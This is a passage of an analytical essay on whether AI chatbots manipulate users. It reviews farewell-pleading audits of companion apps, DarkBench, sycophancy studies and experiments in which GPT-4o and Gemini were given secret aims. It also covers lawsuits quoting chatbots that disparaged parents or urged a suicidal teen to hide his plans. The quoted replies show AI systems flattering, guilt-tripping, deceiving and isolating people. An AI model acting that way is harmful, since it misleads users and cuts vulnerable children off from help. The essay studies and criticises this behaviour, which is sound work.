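The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps; including Flourish would lower it to about 31%.

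The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative answers, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In another 21% or so, the companion implied that leaving would hurt it. The hypothetical good-night reply does both, with "You're leaving already?" and "I'll be lonely." Claims of hurt feelings appeared in about 8% of all answers from the five apps. In other manipulative answers, the companion pressed the user to respond, offered a selfie, or ignored the goodbye. In 13%, it described holding the user back or implied that the user needed its permission to leave.

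Many of these answers are manipulative under more than one account of manipulation. A companion that says it exists only for the user and begs her to stay uses both trickery and pressure. The physical restraint is harder to judge because the researchers chose from popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and someone who has picked a possessive vampire may expect him to grab her arm. But the simulated user had only been making small talk.

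Four exchanges with a simulated stranger also can't show what a companion chatbot says to someone who has confided in it for months. The audit took place before Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats, so the platform's characters may answer differently now.

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its result of zero out of 200 shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The result doesn't show why, because Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose and income, and probably in its hidden instructions.

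### Whether the pleading works

The researchers then tested whether such lines keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes, and didn't know they would earn a bonus for staying. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that answered this way.

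| Jessie's answer | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Hurt feelings ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
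| Something to miss ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |

Every manipulative line kept people chatting longer than the neutral goodbye did. According to the paper's summary, these lines raised engagement by up to 14 times. That figure counts the messages people sent after the chatbot, Jessie, promised "one more thing". It is so large mainly because people who got the neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. Even the "one more thing" line kept people only about 80 seconds longer.

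Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a follow-up with 1,160 adults, those who got the "one more thing" line were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye, but no more inclined to think continuing would be fun. The result was the same whether they had chatted with Jessie for five minutes or fifteen. In the main experiment, anger helped to explain why some people wrote more messages but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because they sent angry replies and then left.

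Guilt explained none of the effect, although we have mostly assumed that the good-night reply works through guilt. The researchers weren't surprised, since people seldom feel guilty about leaving someone they met fifteen minutes ago. The result therefore tells us little about a teenager who regards a companion chatbot as her only friend.

Much of the extra chat came from people trying to leave without being rude. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants had sent at least one more message. Participants repeated that they were leaving in about three quarters of these and answered politely in 43%. One person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to come back after eight. This fits Renzo's account fairly well, because Jessie's lines exploited good manners that people had reason to use elsewhere.

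The most effective line, "I want to say one more thing," is also the hardest to condemn, because it isn't obviously false and curiosity is some reason to stay. On Noggle's account, it would manipulate someone who stayed because she wrongly expected to hear something worthwhile. Participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to stop using the app. The begging put people off much more, so a company that measured use over months might drop the begging and keep this line.

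However, these intentions concerned an imaginary app, and the people reporting them had no attachment to it. Jessie's users also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had decided to leave, so they had less reason to go than someone with a test in the morning.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* often describes the farewells as tactics that apps "deploy", but it leaves open how the behaviour arises. It mentions training, developers' instructions and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes. Chai's developers reported in 2023 that they selected replies to lengthen conversations, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five. The company may have changed its methods since then, but the audit does not show a simple link between pursuing engagement and pleading with users not to leave.

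### Offers of friendship from general assistants

Researchers have run similar tests on general assistants. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sent 660 messages to each of 14 language models, including several versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Each message was designed to provoke one of six "dark patterns", a term for designs that steer users against their own intentions. Three of the models judged all 9,240 replies, including their own, and human experts reviewed samples. On average, 48% of replies showed the dark pattern being tested.

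The pattern called "user retention" covers attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. The average was 77%, with models ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. These figures don't show that most models try to stop people leaving. A model that claimed to treasure a user's company would count even if the user then closed the app.

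Pretending to be a friend can be manipulative on the trickery account, even without any pressure, because it may give someone a false belief. The benchmark can't show whether this pretence changes what people do, since no users took part and each test ended after one reply.

The messages were adversarial, so the 77% also isn't an estimate of how often people encounter this behaviour. The researchers couldn't systematically test the hidden instructions that companies add to their own products, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The comparison between models is more useful than the average. Models from the same company tended to have similar scores, so a company's choices probably make some difference.

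Kran and colleagues say that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but a count of replies can't establish that. A model might praise ChatGPT because its training text did, without anyone at OpenAI wanting it to. The friendship result has the same problem. Mistral 7B scored 93%, although anyone can download it and run it on their own computer, where Mistral doesn't obviously gain from a long conversation. Imitating friendly people or training on polite dialogue could produce that score without any selection for engagement. Sending the same messages to a model at each stage of its training would help separate these explanations.

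### Telling users that they are right

The *DarkBench* tests found sycophancy in 13% of replies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found far more, largely because they counted how often 11 models explicitly endorsed what a user had done, while *DarkBench* checked for slight dishonesty that reinforced the user's opinions.

On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the asker's action in 39% of cases, and the models did so considerably more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of them on average.

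Tossing a coin would also clear about half of these posters, so that figure alone does not show a bias towards the user. The researchers would also need to check how often the models condemned posters whom readers had cleared. The advice questions are better evidence of a bias, because the models and the human advisers answered the same questions and the models were more approving.

A third set contained 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving someone or harming oneself. A typical model gave an explicit verdict on only about 1,400 of them. Among those verdicts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time on average.

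Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such approval affects people. In one, 804 participants read about a dispute, imagined it was theirs, and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the human verdict. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had made the chatbot either sycophantic or not, and the sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do.

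After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were in the dispute. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined disputes were two to three times as large. Yet participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

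Nobody checked whether participants later apologised, so these results show changes only in intention. The study also compared two chatbots, so the gap between them may exist because the flattering one made people less willing to apologise, because the franker one made them more willing, or both. A group that thought about their conflict without a chatbot would help to separate the two effects.

Flattery of this kind puts no pressure on users, but it can still be manipulative under other definitions. If a user was in the wrong and the chatbot convinced her otherwise, it led her into a mistake. The influence may also have been hidden, because the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, and it is harder to notice an omission than to doubt a statement. A user who had behaved well and was told so would have no such complaint.

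Cheng and colleagues argue that people's preference for flattery creates an incentive to train chatbots to flatter. Their results support the existence of that incentive, but don't show that it caused the flattery in the 11 models. The models might have learned to flatter from users' ratings, from hired raters or from text in which friends console one another. OpenAI has attributed part of GPT-4o's flattery to users' ratings, but that evidence covers only one update to one model. Engineers could test the explanation by training two copies of a model, one with user ratings in its reward and one without, and comparing their responses to the Reddit posts.

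### Chatbots with a hidden aim

In two other experiments, researchers gave a chatbot a secret aim. The results show how readily a commercial model will manipulate people if somebody gives it such an aim, but they don't show that released chatbots have one.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 adults each considered three imaginary dilemmas, about either shopping or emotional troubles. Every dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as choosing a product that didn't exist or blaming yourself for a falling-out with a friend. Participants rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

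Some participants used a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to help them. Others used one that had secret instructions to promote one of the harmful options and a summary of the participant's personality. It would earn 100 imaginary points if the participant chose that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third group used a chatbot with the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

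About six in ten shopping decisions shifted for the worse after a conversation with either manipulative chatbot, compared with about three in ten after the helpful one. (The paper gives 28.3% for the helpful chatbot in one place and 35.8% in another.) In the emotional dilemmas, the figures were about 42% and 13%. The list of tactics made little difference to how many decisions shifted, so GPT-4o evidently didn't need it to manipulate people.

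This would count as manipulation on most accounts. It counts even on the intent view, because the researchers wrote the secret instructions and intended the chatbot to mislead people. Among people who used the manipulative chatbot that had no list of tactics, only 13% in the shopping dilemmas and 8% in the emotional ones mentioned an ulterior motive, though the researchers hadn't asked about this directly. More than 85% still called the chatbot helpful.

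The size of the effect is less certain. A decision counted as shifting for the worse even if the participant had moved from one harmful option to another. The choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, were also hypothetical, so participants had no money at stake. On the other hand, the researchers excluded people who reported mental or physical illness, some of whom might have been easier to influence.

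A chatbot that uses more manipulative tactics won't necessarily change more minds. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) separately measured how often a model used such tactics and how it affected people. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model than those in the other tests here, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

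Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini, which was secretly instructed to argue for one side. With about half of these participants, Gemini was also instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. With the rest, it was instructed not to deceive people or invent information.

The researchers had another language model search Gemini's replies about public policy for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it was given the aim but not told to use them. At the lower rate, about 37% of conversations with five replies would contain at least one tactic, if each reply carried the same independent risk (1 − 0.912⁵). These rates are rough because the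 searching model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of hard cases.

Using more than three times as many tactics often made no detectable difference to the outcome. On public policy, both versions of Gemini changed more people's views than the cards did and made more of them willing to sign a petition, but the two versions did not differ significantly. On investments, the tactics made Gemini better at strengthening existing views. Both versions also persuaded more participants than the cards did to stake part of what they believed was a real bonus, and the tactics did not significantly increase this effect. On supplements, Gemini without the tactics was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences, while Gemini with them was better at reversing preferences.

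The investment results show a change in what people did with money they thought was theirs, but they don't show that manipulation caused it. More than nine in ten of the policy replies from the version with only an aim contained none of the eight tactics, so ordinary argument probably caused most of the effect there. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. To isolate the effect of manipulation, they could have Gemini replace every reply that contained a tactic before the participant saw it, then compare the results.

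People agreed less when Gemini appealed to guilt or fear, and more when it disparaged the other side. This is only a correlation, and Gemini may have turned to guilt when it was already failing to persuade them. But Jessie's lines didn't work through guilt either, and when GPT-4o had a list of tactics to choose from, it used guilt trips in only 5% of its replies about emotional troubles and much more often tried to make people feel good. Guilt seems to work poorly between strangers, and the chatbot was a stranger in all these experiments. Gemini's tests didn't cover companionship.

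They also had no comparison group in which Gemini had no secret aim, so they don't show how often it uses these tactics in ordinary conversation. Gemini's aim was to change people's minds, not to keep them talking. A direct test would give one copy of Gemini no aim, tell another only to keep the conversation going, and compare the tactics each used. That would show whether pursuing engagement makes Gemini manipulative, but not whether Google's training gave it that goal.

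### How to test whether engagement is the cause

None of these five studies establishes that a released chatbot manipulates people because doing so keeps them engaged. The companies could test this on their own models. For example, a companion app's engineers could make two copies of a model they haven't yet trained for engagement and train one to make conversations longer. They could train the other the same way but with the scores shuffled, so that each reply is scored by the length of some other conversation picked at random.

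Both copies get the same amount of training on the same replies, but only one copy's scores depend on how those replies affected people. The engineers could then send both copies the farewell messages from the audit. If the copy with real scores pleaded with users to stay much more often, pleading would have become common because of its effect. If both pleaded equally often, the cause would more likely be the original training text, the characters or the hidden instructions. The engineers would still have to ask users why they stayed, as Jessie's makers did, in case the pleading only amused them.

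Outsiders can't do this without the model, but they can test whether popular characters plead more at goodbye than others do. The audit used popular characters on three of its apps, so another team could send the same farewells to randomly chosen characters and compare the replies. A difference wouldn't prove that pleading made the characters popular, since people may like clingy characters for other reasons. For firmer evidence, the platform would have to promote characters at random for a few weeks and record whether the ones that plead at goodbye keep people longest.

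## Whether chatbots turn children against their parents

In those experiments, people talked to a chatbot that was new to them, and nobody measured what children came to think of their parents. The evidence on that question comes mostly from lawsuits, in which families quote replies they found on a child's phone or laptop. Three of these suits describe what a chatbot wrote about a child's family. No court has ruled on whether any of the three accounts is true, so all three remain allegations.

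### The Texas case against Character.AI

Two Texas families sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in December 2024. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) calls the first mother A.F. and her son J.F. A.F. is Mandi Furniss, who later told her story on television and testified to senators as Doe, so news stories about A.F., Furniss and Doe describe the same case.

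The boy, who is autistic, was 15 when he downloaded the app without his parents' knowledge in about April 2023. They had banned social media and set his phone to block apps rated above 12+, but Character.AI was rated 12+ at the time. Over the next few months, the family says, he hid in his room, lost twenty pounds, had panic attacks and raged at his parents about screen time. When his mother took his phone in October, he punched, kicked and bit her. In early November she took the phone while he slept, and found the app because he had been urging a younger sibling to download it.

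Some of what he wrote about his parents was mild. He said that they "tend to be overprotective to a degree", and a character corrected him, saying they were "way too protective" and "won't let you grow up". Another called it "awful" that they took his phone at night. When his mother forgot to buy a pencil sharpener she had promised him, a character called Astolfo suggested that his parents were trying to kill his hobbies and said this would fit their pattern of neglect.

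Popular Science's *AI chatbot suggested a teen kill his parents, lawsuit claims* reproduces the reply that made the case famous, which was about phone limits. The character expressed dismay at a "6 hour window between 8 PM and 1 AM" for using the phone. It said it wasn't surprised to read of children killing their parents after a decade of abuse, and that "stuff like this" helped it understand why. It ended, "I just have no hope for your parents."

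The families' lawyers say the chatbot's message told the boy that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to the limits. The message didn't go quite that far. It expressed sympathy with children who kill, without recommending it, but it did liken a phone rule to ten years of abuse. The details are also inconsistent, since eight in the evening to one in the morning is five hours and the complaint gives the limit as two hours of free time a day. Perhaps the rule had changed, the boy had described it differently, or the model had garbled it.

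A less famous exchange is better evidence because the boy states a plan, receives a reply and appears to give the plan up, all within one conversation. He had begun to hurt himself, and told a character that he planned to show his parents so that they could help. It replied that they didn't "sound like the type of people to care", and he answered, "You're right." If his parents would have helped, the reply left him with a false belief about them when he most needed their help.

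Not every character wrote like this. One asked the boy to promise not to hurt himself again and advised him to call a hotline first. Another, named Bully Xiao, insulted his mother in one chat and scolded him in another for thinking that hurting himself would get him attention.

His parents infer from all this that the app convinced him his family didn't love him, and that it did so because its makers valued long conversations above safety. His mother went further in Good Morning America's *AI chatbot dangers* (2025), saying that the app "would intentionally manipulate a child to turn them against their parents". The screenshots are good evidence that several characters disparaged her, but no evidence that anybody wanted them to. The mother of the other child in the suit, a girl who first used the app at nine, complains of sexualised chats and dependence on the app, but not of hostility towards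 herself.

Character.AI would not comment on the suit. It told Popular Science that it aimed to be "both engaging and safe" and was creating a different experience for teenagers, including a separate model. A notice under the chat box told users to treat everything a character said as fiction, according to KIOS's *Lawsuit*, a story from NPR. The notice is a weaker defence than it sounds, because a boy can know that Astolfo is fictional and still accept the character's opinion of his mother.

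### How the Texas case ended, and the bankruptcy

Character.AI first tried to move the dispute into private arbitration. The boy's mother told senators in *Testimony of A.F* (2025) that the company relied on a contract he had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. Mealey's reported in *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) that a magistrate judge let one child's claims return to court in October 2025 after an arbitrator found the arbitration clause didn't cover them.

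Three months later, Character.AI and Google agreed "in principle" to settle several families' lawsuits, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Duffy reported for CNN that court documents showed settlements in Megan Garcia's case and in four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. A settlement doesn't decide who was right, and lawyers will probably never cross-examine anyone about the Texas screenshots.

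Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, but the app has not closed. The company filed under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, which lets a business keep running while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. It said it would wind the platform down if nobody made a workable bid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund, then won the auction with an offer worth about $32 million. Infobae reported on 4 December that a Delaware court would consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and that the company hoped to complete it by the end of the month.

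CNA reports that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects children's privacy, and a coalition of states has objected to the sale of users' chats in general. But the children's chats are the best record of what the characters told them about their parents, and it is unclear whether any independent researcher will ever study it.

### Two cases about general assistants

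Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after he died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT served as his "suicide coach", a phrase that appears in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the Senate hearing where his father testified. Some of the messages in their complaint are about his family. When Adam wrote that he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, the chatbot answered that his brother might love him but had only met the side Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. Another time it told him that it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother about his pain. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of what he was planning so that someone would stop him, it urged him to keep the sign hidden.

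These messages present the chatbot as the one who really knows him, and they encourage secrecy. They don't call anyone in the family cruel or controlling, but they may be more dangerous than insults would be. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. It says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than a hundred times, and that the family's lawyers chose excerpts that need more context.

The case was still open in November 2026, when AFP listed it among the wrongful-death suits that OpenAI faces. A San Francisco court is handling 33 suits against the company together, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families there are finding out whether the law can hold a chatbot's developer responsible at all, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) puts the question. (Eight states have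 brought suits of their own, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.)

The third case concerns a girl in North Carolina whom court papers call Emma. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT on its laptops, but she used the AI mode on Google's search page. According to the family's timeline in NDTV's *13-Year-Old Used School Laptop To Plan Suicide With Google Gemini, Lawsuit Claims*, she began in September 2025 with ordinary questions, such as where Google's name came from, and by December was asking about anxiety and depression. Her lawyers say she exchanged about 3,200 messages with the AI mode in February, more than a hundred a day.

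The parents of a 13-year-old girl allege that Gemini told her she had serious mental illnesses and persuaded her to trust it more than them or her school's counsellors. Știrile ProTV's *Google, dat în judecată de părinții unei fete de 13 ani* reports the second claim, quoting the complaint in Romanian. Her lawyers also say Gemini coached her to hide her distress from her family, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*. In March 2026 the school's monitoring software flagged a document about her funeral. The alert went to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier. The counsellor passed it on, and the girl's parents stepped in before she attempted suicide.

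Google says it is reviewing the claims and takes them seriously. It told AFP that its AI mode has safeguards against self-harm, as Khaleej Times reported in *Google sued after 13-year-old allegedly used AI search to plan suicide, funeral* (2026). The parents sued in a California state court on 2 November, and Google moved the case to federal court two days later, according to CNA's *Google faces claims student used AI chat on US school laptop*. The claims about the chats were still untested in early December.

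### Fifty hours on children's accounts

For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), two American advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, looked for harmful replies on Character.AI. Adult researchers posed as children, using accounts with children's ages, and talked to the site's characters for 50 hours. They logged 669 harmful interactions, about 13 an hour. The largest category, with 296, was grooming or sexual exploitation, and another 173 interactions involved emotional manipulation or encouraging dependence. Some characters told the supposed child to hide a romance from their parents.

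This is strong evidence that harmful replies were easy to get on a child's account in 2025, before the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat, but much weaker evidence about whether chatbots turn children against their parents. A character that asks a child to keep a romance secret does come between her and her parents, but the total of 669 is not a count of attacks on parents, and most of it concerns other things.

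The testers were also adults who knew what they were looking for. They chose the characters and wrote the child's side of every conversation, so their rate of 13 an hour may be higher or lower than what a real twelve-year-old would encounter. To test specifically whether the chatbots turn children against their parents, they could have had half the pretend children complain about home and half speak fondly of it.

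### Four explanations

Even if the quoted replies are genuine and typical, there are at least four possible explanations for them, and the plaintiffs in the Texas complaint mention all four without choosing one. The predictions below are inferences from how each explanation works, and no published experiment has compared the explanations.

The strongest accusation is that someone designed the chatbot to isolate children. If so, it should criticise parents even when a child speaks well of them, and bring them up when the child hasn't. It should treat friends, teachers and clergy the same way. There should also be evidence inside the company, such as a hidden instruction or a training target. Many people who seem to make this accusation are making a different one. Megan Garcia and Meetali Jain, a lawyer for the Texas families, both describe companies that want children's time. Garcia (2025)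 told senators that companies "intentionally designed" chatbots to hook children, and Jain told Popular Science that a teenager who gets hooked early is worth more to a company than an adult.

The second explanation is that training a chatbot for continued use could still turn children against their parents, because parents who limit use reduce what the training rewards. Suppose a boy is allowed two hours a day, and some reply makes him slightly more likely to argue for a third or sneak the phone upstairs. Over a month he sends more messages, so training that counts the whole month will favour that reply. In that case, hostility towards parents should centre on limits to use and grow after training for engagement. If training counts only the current conversation, the hostility could concern any grievance, since encouraging it may keep the boy typing.

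The third explanation is that the chatbot simply agrees with whatever the child complains about. Researchers have often found chatbots agreeing with users this way in other settings, and it can easily go against parents because they aren't in the conversation. If this explanation is right, the chatbot isn't biased against parents, and it should also agree when a child says his mother was kind to drive him to practice.

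The last possibility is that the chatbot is playing a role and imitating fiction. Teenagers in novels and on internet forums often have dreadful parents, and a sympathetic friend in such a story says so. If this is the explanation, the replies should vary mostly with the character the chatbot plays. For example, it should sneer when playing a bully and defend the boy's mother when playing a kindly aunt.

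| Explanation | When the child praises his parents | Which complaints bring hostile replies | After training for engagement | Between characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design to isolate | Finds fault with them anyway | Any, and some replies raise the subject unprompted | Depends on the design | Much the same |
| Reward for continued use | Mostly leaves it alone | Chiefly those about limits on use, if training counts later days | Hostility grows | Much the same, if they share a model |
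| Agreement | Joins in | Any, in step with the child | Grows only if agreeing keeps people talking | Small differences |
| Role-play and imitated fiction | Depends on the part | Whatever suits the story | Little change | Large differences |

A company could test these predictions with simulated teenagers and two copies of a model, one from before engagement training and one from after. The teenagers would complain equally angrily about phone limits and about having to eat vegetables. In an invented example, the earlier copy disparages the parents in 10% of replies to each complaint, while the later copy does so in 30% of replies about phones and 12% of replies about vegetables. The second explanation predicts this larger rise for phones. If both rates had risen to 30%, training would have made the model more willing to take the child's side about anything.

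### How well each fits the cases

Most of the Texas replies look like agreement. The boy complains and a character takes his side. Two of these complaints, about the sharpener and a song lyric his mother disliked, had nothing to do with how long he could use the app. Many of the hostile replies concern screen limits, but so do many of his complaints, so the number of those replies alone doesn't favour the second explanation.

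Agreement can't explain all of the replies. One character, modelled on the singer Billie Eilish, called him a "spoiled kid" for not doing something about his parents. That insult is more typical of a character in a drama than of a flatterer, and users would expect hostility from a character named Bully Xiao. The family's own lawyers say many replies resemble the outrage on internet forums.

The replies were inconsistent, which counts against the idea that the chatbot was designed to isolate the boy. A chatbot designed to cut him off from help should not tell him to call a hotline, though a badly built one might. The family also found chats in which characters cited the Bible to persuade him that Christians were hypocrites, after which he stopped going to church. This looks like isolation from more than his parents, but the characters could equally have been responding to his own grumbling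 about church. The complaint doesn't establish who raised the subject.

A company that wanted the boy's time would also have had reason to avoid provoking fights at home. His rages led his mother to search his phone, and she took it away when she found the app. If training rewarded months of use, it might favour responses that encourage quiet distrust of parents over ones that provoke anger, because a quiet child is less likely to lose his phone.

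For this reason, the reply about Adam Raine's brother is harder to explain away than anything in the Texas case. Adam had said something warm about his brother, and a chatbot that merely agreed would have replied warmly too. This one suggested that his brother didn't really know him. Training that rewarded continued use could produce such a reply, because a lonely boy who is close to his brother may spend less time with a chatbot. So could imitation of romantic fiction, where "nobody understands you as I do" is a familiar line. The flattering GPT-4o update described earlier can't be responsible, because OpenAI released it two weeks after Adam died, though the version before it was flattering too.

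Emma's case fits the role-play explanation least well, since a search page has no character to play. The public accounts are mostly her lawyers' descriptions, and "convinced her to trust it" could summarise many different messages. She asked the chatbot how to stop her "addiction" to talking with it, and its replies to such questions would be a good test. If it regularly gave her a reason to stay, that would support the second explanation. If it told her to close the laptop and find her mother, that would count against both the first and the second.

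On this evidence, agreement and imitation explain most of the quoted replies, and a design to isolate children explains the fewest. A reward for continued use may also have played a part, but screenshots can't confirm it. These explanations overlap, since training for engagement may have made a chatbot so agreeable. In that case, a company's wish for longer conversations would have hurt a family through flattery, without the model treating parents as obstacles.

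### What the transcripts can't show

The screenshots seem to be authentic. Character.AI lets users edit a character's replies, but it labels edited replies, and the Texas lawyers told NPR that nobody had edited the ones in their screenshots. Authentic excerpts can still mislead, because lawyers naturally pick the worst, and the families' lawyers describe theirs as "just a fraction" of what the parents found.

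If the boy received 10,000 replies in seven months and half a percent of them disparaged his parents, that would be 50 replies, enough for a shocking complaint. If 30% did, there would be 3,000, or about fourteen a day, but the complaint might look the same. Those are different experiences, and finding out which he had would require the full logs. OpenAI's point about context is fair for the same reason, though a hundred suggestions to get help don't make up for one message telling a boy to hide his plans from the people who could help him.

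There is also no base rate for children in general. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media was right when he told the same Senate hearing that there was "real harm already documented", but the cases Torney (2025) described don't show how common that harm is. If one in ten thousand of Character.AI's roughly 2.1 million declared under-18 accounts in America held conversations like the Texas boy's, that would be 210 children. If one in a hundred did, it would be 21,000. A handful of lawsuits is compatible with either figure, because most families never read the chats and few of those who do will sue.

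It is harder still to show that the replies caused the hostility. The order of events somewhat supports the Texas family, who say their son had never been violent and changed soon after he downloaded the app. But he was 15, he had left school after a bad time there, and that autumn he asked to go back and his parents refused. He may have been furious about losing the app, as some boys are about losing a video game, regardless of what its characters said about his mother. Or he may already have been unhappy and gone to the chatbots looking for agreement.

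Dated logs would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could check whether his complaints grew harsher after hostile replies than after neutral ones, and whether phrases he used at home had first appeared in the chats. Even then, a boy already heading for a quarrel might provoke both the hostile reply and the quarrel. The exchange in which he gave up his plan to tell his parents is stronger evidence than the rest of the record because he had stated the plan, so interpreting the exchange doesn't depend on reconstructing seven months.

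### Why children are more exposed

Many children start to question their parents' rules in early adolescence, as a normal part of growing up. This gives them a lot to complain about, so a chatbot that agrees with complaints will say worse things about a fourteen-year-old's parents than about a forty-year-old's. A friend who hears the same complaint may have met the child's mother, or can at least compare her with their own, whereas the chatbot has only the child's account of her, written when the child was angriest.

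Teenagers also care intensely about how their peers see them, while their capacity for self-control keeps developing into their twenties. In a 2005 experiment, the psychologists Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had 306 people in three age groups play a driving game, either alone or with friends. People took more risks with friends, and the effect was stronger among teenagers and students than among adults. Companion chatbots imitate this kind of company, and they are available even late at night. A chatbot character that tells a boy to stop being a baby and stand up to his parents is doing roughly what a friend in the passenger seat does.

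That comparison is an extrapolation, because the experiment used real friends and measured risk-taking in a game. Nobody has shown that a character's jeering affects teenagers as a friend's does. Factors other than age also matter. The Texas boy was autistic and learning at home, and we can't tell from one case whether either fact made him easier to influence or just gave him more free time.

Children depend on their parents for help in a way that adults don't. A thirty-year-old woman who comes to believe that her mother doesn't care about her can still ring a doctor, a colleague or her sister. A thirteen-year-old usually needs a parent to notice that something is wrong, make a doctor's appointment and drive her there.

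## What the companies knew and how the law treats intent

Even if chatbots intend nothing, the families' accusation may still be true of the people who build and sell them, as the Texas mother suggested to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

Suppose a company's chatbot regularly tells teenagers, "You're leaving already? I'll be lonely." Its staff might have intended to manipulate teenagers by making them feel guilty. They might have wanted only longer conversations, but foreseen that guilt would be part of why teenagers stayed. Or they might have failed to check what the chatbot said to people who were leaving. An email praising the guilt trip would be evidence of intent. A manager's decision to release the chatbot after reading a report on why people stayed would show foresight. Failing to check leaves the least evidence, since the main sign of it is the absence of a test.

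Much of the public evidence comes from lawsuits by American states. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on 8 January 2026. (The De Freitas who audited companion apps' farewells is a different person.) The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) first appeared with many passages blacked out. Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October and shared it with Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*.

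A week later Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, alleging breaches of consumer protection law and a public nuisance, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. All the states' claims about the two companies' motives and knowledge are allegations.

### Whether anyone aimed at manipulation

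Coleman alleges that Character.AI's design "intentionally deceives users into believing that the chatbot is a real person" and stirs their emotions in order to manipulate what they do. To support this, he reproduces App Store reviews from August 2024, taken from Megan Garcia's lawsuit. Reviews can show that the characters fooled people, but not that anyone at the company wanted them to. The company's help pages did describe the characters as "good at pretending to be real", but that could describe a convincing performance with no intent to deceive. The company also put disclaimers on the chats. Coleman responds that characters could contradict the disclaimers by telling users they were real.

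Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, comes closest to making the same charge against OpenAI. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), she alleges that the company set out to maximise compulsive use among minors through "manipulative design tactics" and a trained tendency to agree. But in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, she says OpenAI wanted young people engaged so that it could collect their personal data. That is a motive for seeking engagement, not for manipulating users. Mayes also calls ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic", which is doubtful, since researchers have found flattery in many companies' models.

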